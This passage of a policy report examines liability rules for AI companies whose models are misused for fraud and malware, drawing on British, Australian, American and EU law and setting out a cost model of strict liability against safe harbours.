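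Australia has taken this broader approach. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, allows the government to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Companies that fail to do so can face fines of around A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from any company that failed in its duties, but refunds are not automatic. This negligence rule covers several industries, while Britain's rule covers one and is close to strict liability. Nobody has yet measured the Australian law's effect on fraud, as Frontier did for the British rule.

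An AI company is more like the online platform than the bank. It may help a fraudster write messages or build a fake shop, but it does not handle the money and usually does not know who the victim is. The British rule works because each claim concerns a particular payment between two known firms. The victim does not need to prove how the fraud began.

### What American courts require

American courts have made it difficult to sue a company for its customers' wrongs. After an Islamic State gunman killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, Alassaf's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. They relied on a law that makes anyone who knowingly gives "substantial assistance" to an act of terrorism liable for damages. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) explains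 that such assistance means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Offering the same service to everyone and failing to remove terrorists is not enough. Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* notes that the court left open possible liability for a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells a very dangerous product.

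The court went further in a copyright case in March 2026. Music companies had sued the internet provider Cox over subscribers who shared songs illegally. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the companies relied on more than 163,000 notices from a monitoring firm and argued that Cox kept repeat offenders for their subscription money while it disconnected people who did not pay their bills. If so, Cox could close accounts but had no financial reason to close these. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in damages.

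The Supreme Court reversed the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service was "tailored" to it. Knowing that a particular customer will break the law is not enough.

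The ruling also weakened an existing safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they take specified precautions. Since 1998 American copyright law has protected online services that, among other things, close the accounts of repeat infringers. Cox had lost that protection because it had no reasonable policy for closing them. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", which leaves them little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions.

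The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over users' copyright infringement. The ruling does not decide cases about malware, and a malware victim could also argue that the model was a badly designed product, as people do with unsafe cars. An AI company may have a weaker defence than a social network. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers only information provided by someone else, and an AI model's answer arguably comes from the company itself.

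For now, though, these two cases favour companies with many lawful customers. People who sell a service designed for crime, such as a chatbot advertised for writing malware, are the most exposed to liability. Police can already prosecute many of these sellers, who are often as hard to find and as short of money as the offenders in Lichtman and Posner's argument.

The Cox ruling has one advantage for enforcement. If knowledge alone made a company liable, the company might avoid looking at what its customers do. Lichtman and Posner instead proposed addressing this problem by having courts be sceptical of any company that had deliberately made itself unable to see misuse.

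### Laws and promises about AI

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sued over harm from AI. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would probably have done little about low-skill crime, because it was not meant to cover cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then caused the harm.

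Europe's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for some harm from defective products, including software, even if they were careful. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is still liable if somebody else also contributed to the harm. But only individuals can claim, so a company that loses its data to ransomware cannot. The victim would also have to convince a court that a model was defective because it helped a criminal, which would be a new argument.

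The EU's AI Act works through regulators instead of lawsuits. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties could lead companies to improve safeguards that also stop beginners. But the Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, which few low-skill attacks cause.

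American states have concentrated on even larger harms. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, set a 72-hour deadline for reports. Neither law would require a company to report that a low-skilled user had written a password stealer with its model.

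Lawmakers in Congress and California have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue developers over defective AI products. An early version of California's SB 813, from the same year, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved outside body had certified their models.

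The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Several AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make it harder for a company to neglect its safeguards, but the accord gives victims no right to compensation. The Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models are not on the list.

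### Strict liability, safe harbours and reporting duties

The effect of each kind of rule depends on how often victims can trace their losses to the provider. Suppose misuse of a company's AI model causes £20 million of harm a year, and better screening would cut this to £15 million at a cost of £1 million. The screening is worthwhile for society. Let *q* be the share of the harm for which victims can identify the company and win compensation.

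Under strict liability, the company pays *q* × £20 million without the screening and £1 million + *q* × £15 million with it. Under a safe harbour, it pays nothing to victims if it installs the screening and *q* × £20 million if it does not.

| Rule | *q* | Cost without screening | Cost with screening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1 | £20m | £16m | Screen |
| Strict liability | 0.1 | £2m | £2.5m | Do nothing |
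| Safe harbour | 0.1 | £2m | £1m | Screen |
| Safe harbour | 0.01 | £0.2m | £1m | Do nothing |

Under strict liability, the screening is worthwhile for the company only if *q* is above 0.2. Under a safe harbour the threshold is 0.05, and under ordinary negligence it is between the two. If each victim must prove that the screening would have prevented their own loss, the company risks paying for only £5 million of harm, and the threshold goes back up to 0.2.

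For low-skill crime, *q* is probably tiny. A gamer who loses a connection for ten minutes will not sue anyone, and few businesses could prove that an intruder had used a particular company's model. Strict liability would therefore change little here, even though it is formally the toughest rule. It might still affect how companies handle rare disasters, because victims and investigators have more reason to trace those.

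British payment fraud is different because *q* is high. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that payment firms refunded 88% of eligible losses in the scheme's first 18 months and closed 82% of claims within five business days. Victims did not have to go to court over losses that average a couple of thousand pounds. An AI company could run a similar scheme only if there were some way to connect a crime to an account, such as police finding the chat logs on an offender's computer.

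A safe harbour would suit AI better, but its value depends on which precautions it requires. The evidence favours precautions that act directly on misuse, such as blocking harmful requests, over those that only require a company to send warnings. Regulators would also have to update the requirements, because a company that has met them has no financial reason to do more. To limit over-blocking, the requirements could include a quick appeal for wrongly banned users and a maximum rate of mistaken refusals. The removal laws that Fiala and Husovec criticise do little to punish such mistakes.

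Reporting duties do not depend on *q*. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, though not to search for it. A similar duty for criminal misuse could make AI companies disclose how many banned users return and how often resold access appears. The British experience suggests that publishing such figures would not push companies to do much more. It would mainly show whether their existing bans and blocks have any effect, which regulators need to know before they write those measures into a safe harbour.

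The law can also reach several companies at once, unlike one company's ban. If the same safe harbour covered the businesses that rent out open-weight models, many of them would have a reason to block the same requests, and a banned beginner would have to install a model or find a foreign host. In the invented figures for beginners doing simple tasks, this would raise the effect of a ban from 19% towards 57%. The British rise in international fraud suggests that some offenders would make the extra effort. Those who would not are mostly the casual customers the friction view depends on.
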